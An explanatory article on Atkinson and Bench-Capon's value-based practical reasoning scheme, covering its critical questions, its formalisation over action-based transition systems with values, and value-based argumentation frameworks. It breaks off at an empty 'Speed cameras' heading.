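# Atkinson and Bench-Capon's argument scheme for value-based practical reasoning

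## What is the scheme, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's argument scheme is a template for arguing about what to do. Someone who uses it argues that, in circumstances R, an agent should perform action A, because A leads to new circumstances S, realises a goal G and promotes a value V. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, developed it in the early 2000s so that software agents could propose actions to one another, criticise the proposals and defend them. They and their colleagues have since applied it to legal cases, medical treatment and public consultation on government policy.

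Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, as opposed to theoretical reasoning, which is about what to believe. An argument scheme is a template for a common kind of argument. The argument's conclusion stands unless someone challenges it successfully, and the scheme includes a list of the standard challenges, called critical questions. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme has seventeen critical questions, sixteen from the original work and one they added in 2007 to cover what other agents might do.

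### The practical syllogism

Work on practical reasoning usually starts from the practical syllogism, an argument form dating back to Aristotle. The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave an example in 1975. A man is to be in London at 4.15. If he catches the 2.30 train, he will be in London at 4.15. So he will catch the 2.30.

This looks like a proof, and Aristotle presented such arguments as deductions. But a person can accept both premises and still reasonably stay off the train. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, give three grounds for doing so:

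- There may be other means. Kenny's man could drive, or take an earlier train to be on the safe side.
- He may have other goals. Catching the train excludes whatever else he could have done that afternoon, and he may want one of those things more.
- The journey has side effects, and some of them could be bad enough to make him give up going.

A valid deduction has no such gaps. In her doctoral thesis, *What Should We Do?*, Atkinson (2005) explains the difference with a point from the philosopher John Searle. Anyone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, is committed to believing q. But someone who wants or intends p, and has the same conditional belief, need not want or intend q. A doctor who intends to cure a patient and believes the treatment will hurt does not thereby intend the pain. If the treatment turns out to be painless, the doctor had a false belief, but the intention has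 not failed.

Searle found unsatisfactory a version of the argument that adds the missing considerations to the premises: someone wants E, all things considered, and M is the best way to get it, all things considered, so he does M. Nobody has the time or information to consider everything. Calling M "best" also skips the hard part, since working out what one thinks best is much of what practical reasoning is for.

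### Why rational people disagree about action

People can also disagree about what is best without anyone being mistaken. Searle explained this by direction of fit. There is one actual world with one history, and beliefs have to fit it, so a question of fact has a right answer even if nobody has found it yet. Letting one's wishes influence that answer is wishful thinking. With action, the fit runs the other way, because many futures are possible and people act to try to make the world fit what they want. In the handbook chapter *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that people can disagree about action even when they have full information and their logic is faultless. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate is not being irrational, and neither is a voter who wants higher taxes because she ranks equality above economic growth.

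Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher with a background in law, had come to a similar view by thinking about legal disputes. He argued that people can disagree about a decision without anyone making a logical error, because they may differ about which rule applies, which ends to consider or what meaning to give to values. An argument therefore has to persuade a particular audience, meaning whoever judges it, and may persuade one audience but not another.

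Atkinson and Bench-Capon point to the US Supreme Court, which decided almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018 by five votes to four. One could object that the judges in those cases were disagreeing about what the existing law was, rather than what it should be. Atkinson and Bench-Capon accept that judges try to stay consistent with precedent, but say that where precedent leaves them free, they decide according to how they want the law to be. That is a fair answer in principle, though we can't tell from the voting figures how many of the splits were of that kind.

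### Walton's scheme

If practical arguments are not proofs, they need some other standard. The Liverpool authors took theirs from Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who later examined Atkinson's thesis. Walton treated practical reasoning as presumptive (a view that some argumentation researchers dispute): the argument gives a reason to act, and that reason holds until someone raises a question that its proponent cannot answer. In his sufficient-condition scheme of 1996, an agent has goal G, doing A would be enough to achieve G, and therefore the agent ought to do A. Four critical questions go with it:

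- Are there other ways of achieving G?
- Is it possible to do A?
- Does the agent have other goals that bear on the decision?
- Does A have other consequences that bear on it?

The questions about other ways, other goals and other consequences match the three reasons for not taking the train in Kenny's example. Walton also gave a necessary-condition scheme, for cases where the agent must do A to achieve G. Atkinson and colleagues set it aside as the special case in which there is no alternative.

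Walton designed his schemes for people analysing arguments in ordinary language. Bench-Capon and Atkinson observe in *Argumentation Schemes* that this purpose does not require very rigorous wording. A program needs more precise wording, and "goal" was the word that caused problems.

### State, goal and value

Atkinson and colleagues use a story to illustrate the problem. A traveller in Liverpool is eager to say goodbye to a friend in London, 200 miles away, who is about to leave for Australia indefinitely. To catch him she has to reach London before 4.30 pm. The 1.30 train arrives at 4.15, so she decides to take it.

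She can naturally describe her goal as being in London before 4.30, seeing her friend before he leaves, or seeing him off because friendship requires it. Walton's question about alternatives has different answers for each description. If she wants to be in London on time, the alternatives are other ways of getting there, such as driving. If she wants to see her friend, she need not go to London, since she could drive to Heathrow and say goodbye there. If the friendship is what matters, they need not meet, and a telephone call and an apology may be enough.

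Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore divided Walton's notion of a goal into three elements. A state is a full description of how things are, with every relevant proposition marked true or false. A goal is a feature of the state resulting from an action that the agent wants, as opposed to the features that merely come with it. A value, such as friendship, life or privacy, is the agent's reason for wanting that feature, and an action may promote or demote the value.

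One could object that friendship is only a more general goal, and the farewell a means to it. The story does not rule this out, since a chain of goals from the train to London, then to the farewell and then to friendship would produce the same three sets of alternatives. Atkinson and Bench-Capon insist that values are more than higher goals, because two people can agree on a goal but want it for quite different reasons. A second argument, which seems stronger, concerns comparing actions. If the question about alternatives turns up another action that also achieves G, they point out, Walton's scheme gives no reason to call either action better. Something beyond the goal has to decide between them. In a footnote to *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon later wrote that goals are goals because achieving them promotes values.

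### The scheme in words

With these elements in place, the scheme reads:

> In circumstances R, the agent should perform action A, to bring about new circumstances S, which will realise goal G and so promote value V.

In the story, the friend is in London and about to emigrate (R). The traveller should catch the 1.30 (A), which will get her to London at 4.15 (S). She will then see him (G), which promotes friendship (V).

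Atkinson and colleagues give four conditions for such an argument to hold. R must be the case. Performing A in R must result in S, written apply(A, R, S). G must be true in S, written S ⊨ G. G must promote V, written value(G) = ⟨V, +⟩, where *value* is a function that pairs each goal with a value and a sign (+ for promoted, − for demoted, = for neither). An action may realise several goals and a goal may promote several values, so the proponent puts forward a separate argument for each combination. Meeting all four conditions establishes only a reason for doing A. The stronger claim that the agent should do A can still fail if there is a better reason to do something else.

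In *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues set out a separate version of the template for reasons against acting. In circumstances R the agent should not perform A, because A would bring about S, which would realise G and so demote V. Here G is something the agent wants to avoid, though they still call it a goal. Suppose the traveller had promised to meet a second friend in Liverpool at two o'clock. She would then have an argument of this form for staying, because the train would take her away, the second friend would wait in vain, and that would demote friendship.

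The scheme first appeared in 2003, in *Towards a Computational Account of Persuasion in Law* by Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney (Greenwood is Atkinson's former surname). The 2006 paper in *Synthese* traces it to that work. The later handbook chapter gives a 2004 paper as the first presentation, but the 2003 paper already has the template with all five elements, along with a past-tense version for defending something already done. It treats a court's ruling as an action and lists fifteen ways to attack the case for it. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney increased the number to sixteen in *Justifying Practical Reasoning*, where they asked separately whether the present circumstances are possible and whether the resulting ones are. Atkinson's thesis followed in 2005.

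People rarely state all five elements. Atkinson and colleagues take an example from the debate before the 2003 war: we should invade Iraq to depose Saddam. This sentence gives an action and its result, but leaves the listener to supply the current situation, the goal and the value. The omission helps the speaker, because listeners with different values can each fill in a reason they accept. However, critics may end up attacking a goal the speaker doesn't have. The reply that Saddam has no weapons of mass destruction counts against the proposal only if the goal was to remove such weapons.

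### The critical questions

Once the elements are explicit, a critic can challenge any one of them. These are the sixteen original questions, numbered as in the handbook chapter.

| No. | Question | What it challenges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CQ1 | Are the circumstances really as the proponent believes? | a premise |
| CQ2 | Does the action have the consequences claimed for it? | a premise |
| CQ3 | Do those consequences include the goal? | a premise |
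| CQ4 | Does the goal promote the value? | a premise |
| CQ5 | Could another action bring about the same consequences? | the need for this action |
| CQ6 | Could another action realise the same goal? | the need for this action |
| CQ7 | Is there another way to promote the same value? | the need for this action |
| CQ8 | Does a side effect demote the very value at stake? | the balance of effects |
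| CQ9 | Does a side effect demote some other value? | the balance of effects |
| CQ10 | Does the action also promote some other value? | the reason given |
| CQ11 | Does the action rule out another that would promote some other value? | the opportunity lost |
| CQ12 | Are the circumstances possible? | an element's standing |
| CQ13 | Is the action possible? | an element's standing |
| CQ14 | Are the consequences possible? | an element's standing |
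| CQ15 | Can anything realise the goal? | an element's standing |
| CQ16 | Is the value a legitimate one? | an element's standing |

With each of CQ1 to CQ4, a critic denies one of the four conditions. Perhaps the friend flew out yesterday (CQ1), or engineering work will delay the 1.30 train until five o'clock (CQ2). The train may arrive on time but the farewell still not happen, because the traveller does not know where in London the friend is staying (CQ3). Or the friend may hate goodbyes, so that seeing him off would do the friendship no good (CQ4). The critic can also say what is true instead, but Greenwood and colleagues note that this may shift the burden of proof, since the critic may then have to defend the new claim.

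Walton's single question about alternatives has become CQ5, CQ6 and CQ7. In the story, the alternatives are driving to London (CQ5), driving to Heathrow (CQ6) and telephoning (CQ7). The broken promise to the second friend comes under CQ8. The ticket price comes under CQ9 if the traveller cares about thrift, and an afternoon's work that she would have to miss comes under CQ11.

Greenwood and colleagues explain that CQ10, which asks whether the action has an extra benefit, is most useful for challenging the justification of a past action. An extra benefit is no reason against acting, but a critic may agree that an action was right and dispute why. This matters a good deal in law, because later courts rely on the reason for a decision as well as its result.

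The critic uses CQ12 to CQ16 to ask whether an element belongs in the discussion. For example, the action is impossible if no train leaves at 1.30 on a Sunday (CQ13). A critic who thinks friendship is never a proper ground for a decision would reject it as a value (CQ16).

Atkinson and colleagues also sort the questions by what would settle them. They class CQ1, CQ2, CQ4 and CQ13 as disputes about what is true, which the parties can resolve by investigating or consulting an authority. They class CQ3, CQ12, CQ14, CQ15 and CQ16 as disputes about representation, which arise because the parties are using different language or logic and should have agreed on it beforehand. They class CQ5 to CQ11 as disputes about what is best, where the answer depends on whose preferences count. They want the parties to settle facts and language before they argue about choice.

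Two of these placings look doubtful. Investigation alone is unlikely to establish whether a farewell promotes friendship (CQ4), and a person who denies that some value is legitimate (CQ16) may fully understand the word. If so, disagreement about values affects more of the questions than the seven about choice.

### The contrast with a fixed utility function

Software agents could choose actions before the scheme appeared. Many followed the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program stores what it takes to be true (its beliefs), the goals it might pursue (its desires) and the plans it has committed to (its intentions). Atkinson and colleagues use the example of the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. To generate options, the program uses its current beliefs and intentions to work out which goals it can pursue, then searches a library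 of ready-made plans for those whose preconditions hold. It then filters the options, typically with a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, and commits to the option with the highest score.

This deals with the three problems in Kenny's argument to some extent. The plan library contains every alternative the agent can consider, and the utility function ranks the competing goals. The agent need not consider side effects, because the designer has already done so and put only acceptable plans in the library. The authors call this a pragmatic solution and accept it for some systems. They object that the designer has done the practical reasoning in advance, so the agent cannot consider an option outside its library or revise its preferences when an unforeseen consequence comes to light.

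The part about preferences comes from Searle, who held that people typically arrive at a ranking of their goals through practical reasoning, so not all practical reasoning can start from one. The traveller may not know how she ranks friendship against an afternoon's work until someone suggests the telephone call.

Atkinson also reports Searle's broader attack on decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice. If a man values both his life and twenty-five pence, the axioms seem to imply that there are odds at which he would bet his life against twenty-five pence. Searle said he would accept no such odds, and several decision theorists told him this was irrational. They have a point, since people accept a very small risk of death for a very small gain whenever they cross a road to reach a cheaper shop. But the argument about where preferences come from does not depend on this example.

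The scheme only partly avoids Atkinson and Bench-Capon's own objection. The agents in their 2006 paper still start with a list of actions and a set of desires. For each value, they also have a function that scores, from −1 to 1, how far satisfying a desire promotes or demotes that value. A designer has to supply all of this too. The difference is that other agents can challenge any of the resulting argument's five elements, introduce a fact or an alternative that the first agent lacked, and so reopen the choice.

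## How is the scheme defined over states and joint actions?

A person can usually tell when a critical question applies, but a program needs an exact condition for raising each one, which the scheme in words doesn't provide. In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007) conceded that their way of generating arguments and questions had so far been "rather ad hoc". They therefore restated both in terms of a mathematical model of what a group of agents can do and which states their actions lead to.

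*Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, by Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, uses noughts and crosses to explain why a list of rules prescribing an action for each situation would be simpler but not enough. A program might complete a line if it can, otherwise block its opponent's line, and otherwise take the centre. A critic can ask only whether the program applied these rules correctly. The critic cannot dispute the strategy itself, because the rules don't include where a move leads or why anyone would want that result. This limitation is tolerable in a game, where every player wants to win, but not in an argument between people with different aims.

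Bench-Capon and Atkinson mention the belief-desire-intention model, which they had tried in 2005, as an alternative, but they find a map of states and transitions more natural. Such a map is also public, unlike an agent's beliefs and desires, so two agents can compare their maps and find where they differ.

### States, agents and joint actions

The model they chose is the action-based alternating transition system, or AATS. Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek, also at Liverpool, had used it in 2005 to study rules that restrict what agents may do. It has these parts:

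- Q is a finite set of states. One of them, q0, is the initial state.
- Ag is a finite set of agents.
- Acᵢ is the finite set of actions belonging to agent i. No action belongs to two agents, so my catching a train and your catching it are different actions.
- ρ gives the preconditions. For an action α, ρ(α) is the set of states in which the agent can perform α.
- τ gives the transitions. If the agents perform joint action j in state q, the result is the state τ(q, j).
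- Φ is a finite set of atomic propositions, which are basic statements with no internal structure.
- π gives the facts. For a state q, π(q) is the set of propositions that are true in q.

A joint action consists of one action by each agent, performed at the same time, and J is the set of all such combinations. The agents need not cooperate, so two people who get in each other's way in a corridor have performed a joint action.

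Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005), in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, point out that τ is deterministic, meaning that only one next state can follow from a given state and every agent's action. They also require that every agent always has at least one possible action, and that a joint action is possible exactly when each agent's part of it is.

One agent's action, by contrast, may determine very little of what happens. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, three agents operate a rocket that carries cargo between London and Paris. If one agent tries to load the cargo while another tries to unload it, the cargo stays where it is. If one loads while another moves the rocket, only the move takes effect. So an agent that chooses to load can't predict the result from its own choice alone.

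### Adding values

Wooldridge and van der Hoek's model does not include values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2006), in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, first labelled the arrows in a diagram of a moral dilemma with values, but still stated the arguments in the scheme's ordinary words. In 2007 they added values to the model itself and called the result an AATS+V. Each agent i has a set of values Avᵢ, drawn from an overall set V, and agents may share values. A new function δ takes two states and a value, and returns + if moving from the first state to the second promotes the value, − if the move demotes it, and = if the move does neither.

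In the example of the traveller who wants to say goodbye to her friend in London, the agents are the traveller and the railway. She can catch the 1.30 train or telephone, and the railway can run the train on time or late.

| Traveller | Railway | Resulting state | Friendship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| catches the 1.30 | runs it on time | in London, has seen her friend off | + |
| catches the 1.30 | runs it late | in London, has missed him | = |
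| telephones | runs it on time | in Liverpool, has spoken to him | + |
| telephones | runs it late | in Liverpool, has spoken to him | + |

Because δ takes only states and a value, two actions that lead from the same state to the same state must have the same labels. This fits badly with an example from Bench-Capon and Atkinson. They have to get to Paris for a conference, and one prefers the plane because it is quick, while the other prefers the train because it is pleasant. They remark that how the transition is made matters here, not the state reached. Since δ has no input for the means of travel, a modeller who wants the plane to promote speed and the train to promote comfort has to invent a difference between the two arrival states, such as a proposition that the traveller arrives rested.

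### The formal scheme

Atkinson and Bench-Capon can now replace each line of the scheme with a condition on the model. In the table, x is the state the proponent takes to be current and y is the state she expects to reach. Her proposal is the joint action j, with jᵢ as agent i's part of it, p is the goal and v is the value. (The original has more subscripts.)

| In words | Over the model | In the story |
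| --- | --- | --- |
| In the current circumstances R | the initial state q0 = x, with x ∈ Q | she is in Liverpool and he is in London |
| we should perform action A | agent i should participate in j ∈ J, where jᵢ = α | she catches the 1.30 and it runs on time |
| which will result in new circumstances S | τ(x, j) is y | she is in London and has seen him off |
| which will realise goal G | p ∈ π(y) and p ∉ π(x) | "she has seen him off" becomes true |
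| which will promote value V | δ(x, y, v) is +, for some v ∈ Avᵢ | the move promotes friendship |

Restating the scheme formally changes what it recommends. The version in words recommends an action, while the formal version recommends taking part in a joint action, of which the agent controls only her own share.

The formal scheme also no longer requires the goal itself to promote the value: p must become true and the transition must promote v, but p can be unrelated to v. Suppose the model included the proposition "she holds a used ticket", which also becomes true on the journey. The formal scheme would then license the argument that she should catch the train in order to hold a used ticket, and so promote friendship. Wyner and colleagues say that the scheme's goals have no counterpart in an AATS. *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) later extended the model to represent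 them.

### Three stages and seventeen formulas

Atkinson and Bench-Capon divide practical reasoning into three stages. In problem formulation, the agents build the model by agreeing on what is relevant. In epistemic reasoning, they establish the facts, above all which state they are in. In action selection, they generate arguments from the model and choose between them by ranking the values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this with a trial, where the court first rules on which evidence is relevant and admissible, then resolves conflicts in that evidence, and finally decides the points of law.

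Each critical question challenges an argument of the form just given, belongs to one stage, and has a formula. The table follows the versions in the 2007 paper. In it, j′ is another joint action, z is the state j′ leads to, w is a value other than v, and p′ is a proposition other than p.

| Stage | Question | In dispute | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem formulation | CQ2 | consequences | τ(x, j) is not y |
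| | CQ3 | goal | p ∉ π(y) |
| | CQ4 | value | δ(x, y, v) is not + |
| | CQ12 | possible circumstances | x ∉ Q |
| | CQ13 | possible action | j ∉ J |
| | CQ14 | possible consequences | τ(x, j) ∉ Q |
| | CQ15 | possible goal | p ∉ π(q) for any q ∈ Q |
| | CQ16 | legitimate value | v ∉ V |
| Establishing the facts | CQ1 | circumstances | q0 ≠ x and q0 ∉ ρ(α) |
| | CQ17 | other agents' choices | jᵢ = j′ᵢ, j ≠ j′ and τ(x, j) ≠ τ(x, j′) |
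| Choosing | CQ5 | another way to the consequences | some j′ ≠ j has τ(x, j′) = y |
| | CQ6 | another way to the goal | some j′ ≠ j has τ(x, j′) = y, and p is true in just one of x and y |
| | CQ7 | another way to the value | some j′ ≠ j has τ(x, j′) = z and δ(x, z, v) = + |
| | CQ8 | harm to the same value | τ(x, j) = y, p′ ∈ π(y) and δ(x, y, v) = − |
| | CQ9 | harm to another value | τ(x, j) = y and δ(x, y, w) = − |
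| | CQ10 | benefit to another value | τ(x, j) = y and δ(x, y, w) = + |
| | CQ11 | lost opportunity | δ(x, y, v) = +, and some j′ ≠ j has τ(x, j′) = z and δ(x, z, w) = + |

A critic can strengthen some of these objections by stating what is true instead. For CQ2, the critic adds that τ(x, j) is some other state. For CQ4, the critic adds that δ(x, y, v) is −, so the action demotes the value it was supposed to promote.

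Atkinson and colleagues had earlier grouped CQ2, CQ4 and CQ13 with CQ1 as factual disputes that investigation could settle. The 2007 paper moves all three to problem formulation and, more plausibly, describes CQ4 as a difference in how agents value states of affairs. Agents can therefore disagree about values while they are building the model, before anyone ranks those values.

### Why joint actions need a further question

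The original scheme did not represent other people's choices. In the traveller's model, if she catches the 1.30, she says farewell to her friend when the railway runs the train on time and misses her friend when it does not. Her action is the same in both joint actions (jᵢ = j′ᵢ), but the resulting states differ, which is the condition for CQ17. A critic who raises CQ17 accepts that the proposed joint action would lead to y but doubts that the other agents will do their part.

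Bench-Capon and Atkinson acknowledge in a footnote that CQ2 could cover such cases. They keep CQ17 separate so that an agent can distinguish an action that fails because of what someone else did from one that fails through natural causes such as the weather. The distinction is useful because an agent can bargain with another party, such as a railway, whose actions might cause the failure. It is hard to maintain in practice because τ is deterministic, so a modeller who is unsure of an outcome has to represent the uncertainty as an agent's choice.

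Wyner and colleagues model British road-safety policy with the government, motorists and "Nature" as agents. If the government installs speed cameras, the motorists may or may not slow down, and Nature may or may not reduce fatal accidents. The model has three outcomes for cameras, and only one promotes life. A critic can object that the other two are possible, but this objection comes under CQ17 whether the motorists' action or Nature's leads to the outcome.

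Their program also narrows CQ17, raising it only if others could bring about a different state that would fail to promote the value. Under the 2007 formula, a critic can raise it whenever others could bring about a different state, even one that would serve the proponent just as well.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon assign CQ17 to the stage of establishing the facts. This is slightly awkward because the other agent may not have decided what to do yet. Its choice will depend on its own practical reasoning, so answering CQ17 involves predicting that choice as much as establishing a fact.

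### Two agents with different models

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate all seventeen questions with an abstract example. Agent i tracks three propositions and so distinguishes eight states, q1 to q8. Agent k tracks only two and distinguishes four, q1 to q4. Agent i's model also has more actions and values than agent k's.

Much of the disagreement between i and k about formulation arises because k's model lacks the third proposition. Agent k can object that i's initial state (CQ12), some of i's actions (CQ13) and all consequences involving the third proposition (CQ14) fall outside the scenario. It can also object that the proposition cannot be realised as a goal (CQ15) and that v5, one of i's values, labels no transition in k's model (CQ16). Most of these objections would probably disappear if k accepted the third proposition as relevant.

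The other two disagreements concern parts of the scenario that both agents recognise. Agent i thinks the joint action jn leads from q1 to q3, while k thinks it leads to q2 (CQ2). Agent i also thinks that moving from q2 to q4 promotes the value v2, while k thinks it demotes v2 (CQ4). Adding a proposition to k's model would not by itself resolve either disagreement.

The example for CQ1 is less successful. Agent k believes they are in q1 and i believes they are in q7. But the paper explains that k cannot tell q1 from q7, so k's belief is compatible with i's. To dispute the facts with i, k would first have to accept the third proposition and then disagree about whether it is true.

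For CQ17, Atkinson and Bench-Capon suppose that jn and another joint action, jm, are both available in q1, and that agent k would do the same thing in each. Agent i's action then determines which state they reach, and k can ask whether i will do its part of jn.

Most of the questions about choice arise within i's model alone. In q7, i could propose jf, which leads to q6 and promotes v1. The joint action jl also leads to q6 (CQ5). A third, jb, would promote v5, which can no longer be promoted once the agents are in q6 (CQ11). In q1, jn promotes v1 but demotes v2 (CQ9). In q6, je promotes both v3 and v4, so two agents could agree to perform it for different reasons (CQ10). Agents who agree on the model and the facts will generate the same arguments, but they can still disagree because they rank the values differently.

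### Do the formulas match the questions?

Several of the printed formulas do not express the questions they are paired with. Except where a source is named, the objections below come from checking the formulas against the definitions.

The formulas do not show whose model each symbol belongs to, which causes a problem in CQ14. A critic who raises this question asserts that τ(x, j) is not in Q, but by definition τ returns only members of Q. The formula makes sense if τ comes from the proponent's model and Q from the critic's. The same reading works for all the questions about formulation, which are meant to bring out differences between two models. Labelling each symbol as the proponent's or the critic's would fix the problem.

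CQ8 is harder to repair. It belongs to the stage of choosing, when the agents share a model, and its formula requires δ(x, y, v) to be −, while the argument under attack requires it to be +. Since δ gives one answer, no critic can raise CQ8 against a valid argument within one model. Yet the situation CQ8 describes is ordinary. Given her promise to the second friend in Liverpool, the traveller would both promote and demote friendship by catching the train. The paper's illustration of CQ8 avoids the contradiction only by using both models, with k holding that reaching q2 promotes v1 and i holding that it demotes v1, which repeats the stronger form of CQ4.

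A modeller could avoid the problem by treating friendship with each person as a separate value, much as Atkinson and Bench-Capon separated one person's life from another's in their moral dilemma. The objection then falls under CQ9, and CQ8 becomes redundant. Alternatively, the model could record promotion and demotion separately. Wyner and colleagues' program keeps a list of each for every transition, so a value could appear in both lists, although none does in their example.

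The formulas for CQ5, CQ6, CQ7 and CQ11 require a different joint action, but not a different action by the agent who is deciding. Suppose the traveller proposes to telephone while the train runs on time. Telephoning while the train runs late is a different joint action with the same result, so it is an alternative by the formula for CQ5, even though she telephones in both cases. Adding the condition jᵢ ≠ j′ᵢ corrects this. Wyner and colleagues' program requires a different action by the agent for CQ7 and CQ11, two of the nine questions it covers.

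CQ11's formula is also satisfied when the proposed action would itself promote w, or when the agent could promote w later, though she loses nothing in either case. Wyner and colleagues exclude values that the proposed action also promotes. Dealing with later opportunities would take a larger change because, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon later noted, the original scheme covers only the next state.

CQ6 looks like a misprint. It should be about another route to the goal through a different state, as when the traveller drives to Heathrow to see her friend there. As printed, the alternative has to lead to y, so every case of CQ6 is already a case of CQ5. The paper's example does not fit the printed formula either: jb is given as an alternative to jf in q7, but jb cannot lead to q6 if reaching q6 puts v5 out of reach. Bench-Capon and Atkinson print a corrected version with z in place of y. The later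 handbook chapter repeats the uncorrected version.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that CQ3 reduces to CQ2. They had intended CQ3 for disagreements about what follows from the basic facts, but in an AATS every proposition is a basic fact. The handbook chapter also allows the goal to be a proposition that becomes false. If a government wants "road deaths are excessive" to become false, CQ3's formula, p ∉ π(y), is satisfied exactly when the policy works, so a critic raising CQ3 would be objecting to a successful policy.

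A critic also has trouble making some simple factual objections. If no train leaves at 1.30 on a Sunday, the critic cannot use CQ13 to object that the traveller can't catch one, because J contains every combination of the agents' actions, including those they cannot currently perform. The critic has to use CQ2 instead and argue that τ(x, j) is undefined.

The most serious gap is in CQ1, because it affects the simplest objection, that the proponent is wrong about the circumstances. Suppose the friend flew out yesterday. The traveller is wrong about the circumstances, so q0 ≠ x. But the formula also requires that she be unable to perform the action, and she can still catch the train. CQ2 doesn't cover the case either, because the train would have taken her to the farewell if the circumstances had been as she believed. Wyner and colleagues deal with this by separating two objections that the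 worded question combines. One is that the action is impossible in the actual state, and the other is that it is possible but will have different consequences. In their program, the critic only issues a warning if the proponent has the circumstances wrong but the action is still possible and would still promote the value.

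## How does an agent use the scheme to decide what to do?

Once an agent has built its model and worked out which state it is in, it can produce an argument for an action from every transition that promotes one of its values, and an argument against an action from every transition that demotes one. These arguments usually conflict, so the agent needs its ranking of the values to decide between them.

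### Crossing a river

Atkinson and Bench-Capon demonstrated this on an old puzzle in a 2007 journal article and again in their handbook chapter. A farmer is coming home from market with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds. He has to cross a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. Without him there, the chicken will eat the seeds and the dog will eat the chicken.

The farmer's values, from most to least important, are:

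- Keeping the chicken and keeping the seeds, which rank equally.
- Progress. Taking a possession to the far bank promotes it, and returning to an earlier state demotes it.
- Not carrying things back. Bringing a possession back to the near bank is a setback, but a smaller one than repeating a state.
- Friendship. The farmer brought the dog for company, so travelling with it promotes friendship.

He considers only the next move each time.

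| Crossing | To | With | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | far bank | chicken | This is progress, and any other crossing loses the chicken or the seeds. |
| 2 | near bank | nothing | Staying put or bringing the chicken back would repeat a state. |
| 3 | far bank | dog | The dog and the seeds both offer progress, but the dog is also company. |
| 4 | near bank | chicken | The dog would eat it if he left it, and bringing the dog back would repeat a state. |
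| 5 | far bank | seeds | This is progress, and taking the chicken would repeat a state. |
| 6 | near bank | nothing | Carrying the dog back would be a setback that outranks its company. |
| 7 | far bank | chicken | This is progress, and everything is now across. |

The puzzle has two seven-crossing solutions, which differ in whether the dog or the seeds cross first. At the third crossing, the value of friendship gives the farmer a reason to take the dog first. But he travels with the dog once in either solution, so he gets its company sooner, not more of it. He has a reason to prefer one solution only because he considers a single move.

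Atkinson and Bench-Capon correctly say that the farmer needs no lookahead, but the modeller has built some knowledge of the puzzle into the values. If carrying something back were considered as bad as repeating a state, the farmer would take the dog back at the fourth crossing for company, undoing his previous move.

Progress also doesn't fit the formal definition of promotion, because δ depends only on the states before and after a move. The first crossing with the chicken promotes progress. If the farmer then brought the chicken back and rowed it over again, he would move between the same two states, but the label should be − because he would be repeating himself. δ can't return both + and − for the same pair of states. Atkinson and Bench-Capon let a label depend on the action as well in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others* (2016), but here the action is the same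 both times. A modeller could solve the problem by including in each state a record of the states already visited. The model would still be finite, though much larger.

### Value-based argumentation frameworks

When more arguments attack one another in several directions, the agent needs a systematic way to decide which ones stand. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* supplied one in 2002 by extending an earlier model by Phan Minh Dung. Dung treated a debate as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows, and ignored the arguments' content. In his model, an attack always defeats its target unless another argument defeats the attacker.

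A value-based argumentation framework, or VAF, has five parts: a finite set of arguments, the attacks between them, a set of values, a function *val* that gives each argument one value, and a set of audiences, each of which is an ordering of the values. If argument A attacks argument B, A defeats B for an audience unless that audience prefers val(B) to val(A). An attack between arguments with the same value therefore always succeeds.

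This allows an audience to accept two arguments that conflict. In the Paris example, someone who prefers comfort to speed can agree that the plane is quicker and still take the train. But preferences should not override facts. If there is a train strike, nobody can get to Paris by train, however much they value comfort. In *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) therefore give factual arguments the value "truth", which every audience has to rank first.

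An audience accepts a preferred extension, which is a set of arguments that meets three conditions. No member defeats another, the set defeats every outside argument that defeats a member, and no larger set containing it meets the first two conditions.

In Dung's model, cycles of attacks can give a graph several preferred extensions or only an empty one. If two arguments attack each other, an agent can accept either. If three attack each other in a ring, the agent can accept none of them, because accepting one defeats the second, which leaves the third free to defeat the first. Values break these cycles if each cycle contains at least two of them. Somewhere in the cycle, an argument with the value the audience ranks lowest attacks an argument with a higher one, and that attack fails. Once the audience has discarded all the failed attacks, no cycles remain, and the graph has exactly one preferred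 extension, which is not empty. A program can find it by accepting every argument that nothing defeats, removing those that the accepted ones defeat, and repeating. The proof requires the audience to rank all the values in a cycle, since an attack between two unranked values succeeds.

Bench-Capon also found that some arguments under attack are acceptable to every audience. Suppose argument a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a, where a and b have the value red and c has the value blue. An audience that prefers blue accepts c because b's attack on it fails. An audience that prefers red also accepts c, because c's attack on a fails and a therefore defeats b, c's only attacker.

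For one audience, finding the answer takes polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the number of arguments. Questions about all possible audiences are harder, because k values have k! orderings. Paul Dunne and Bench-Capon showed in 2004 that deciding whether at least one audience would accept an argument is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a proposed ordering leads to acceptance, but nobody knows a method that finds such an ordering quickly in every case. Deciding whether every audience would accept the argument is coNP-complete. A program can quickly confirm that a given ordering leads to rejection, but nobody knows a quick way to rule out all such orderings in every case. These limits matter little when there are few values, because there are then few orderings to check.

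*Generating Intentions Through Argumentation* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2005) proposed using VAFs as the filter in a belief-desire-intention agent. The agent would use the scheme to generate candidate actions and a VAF to select which ones to commit to.

### Speed cameras

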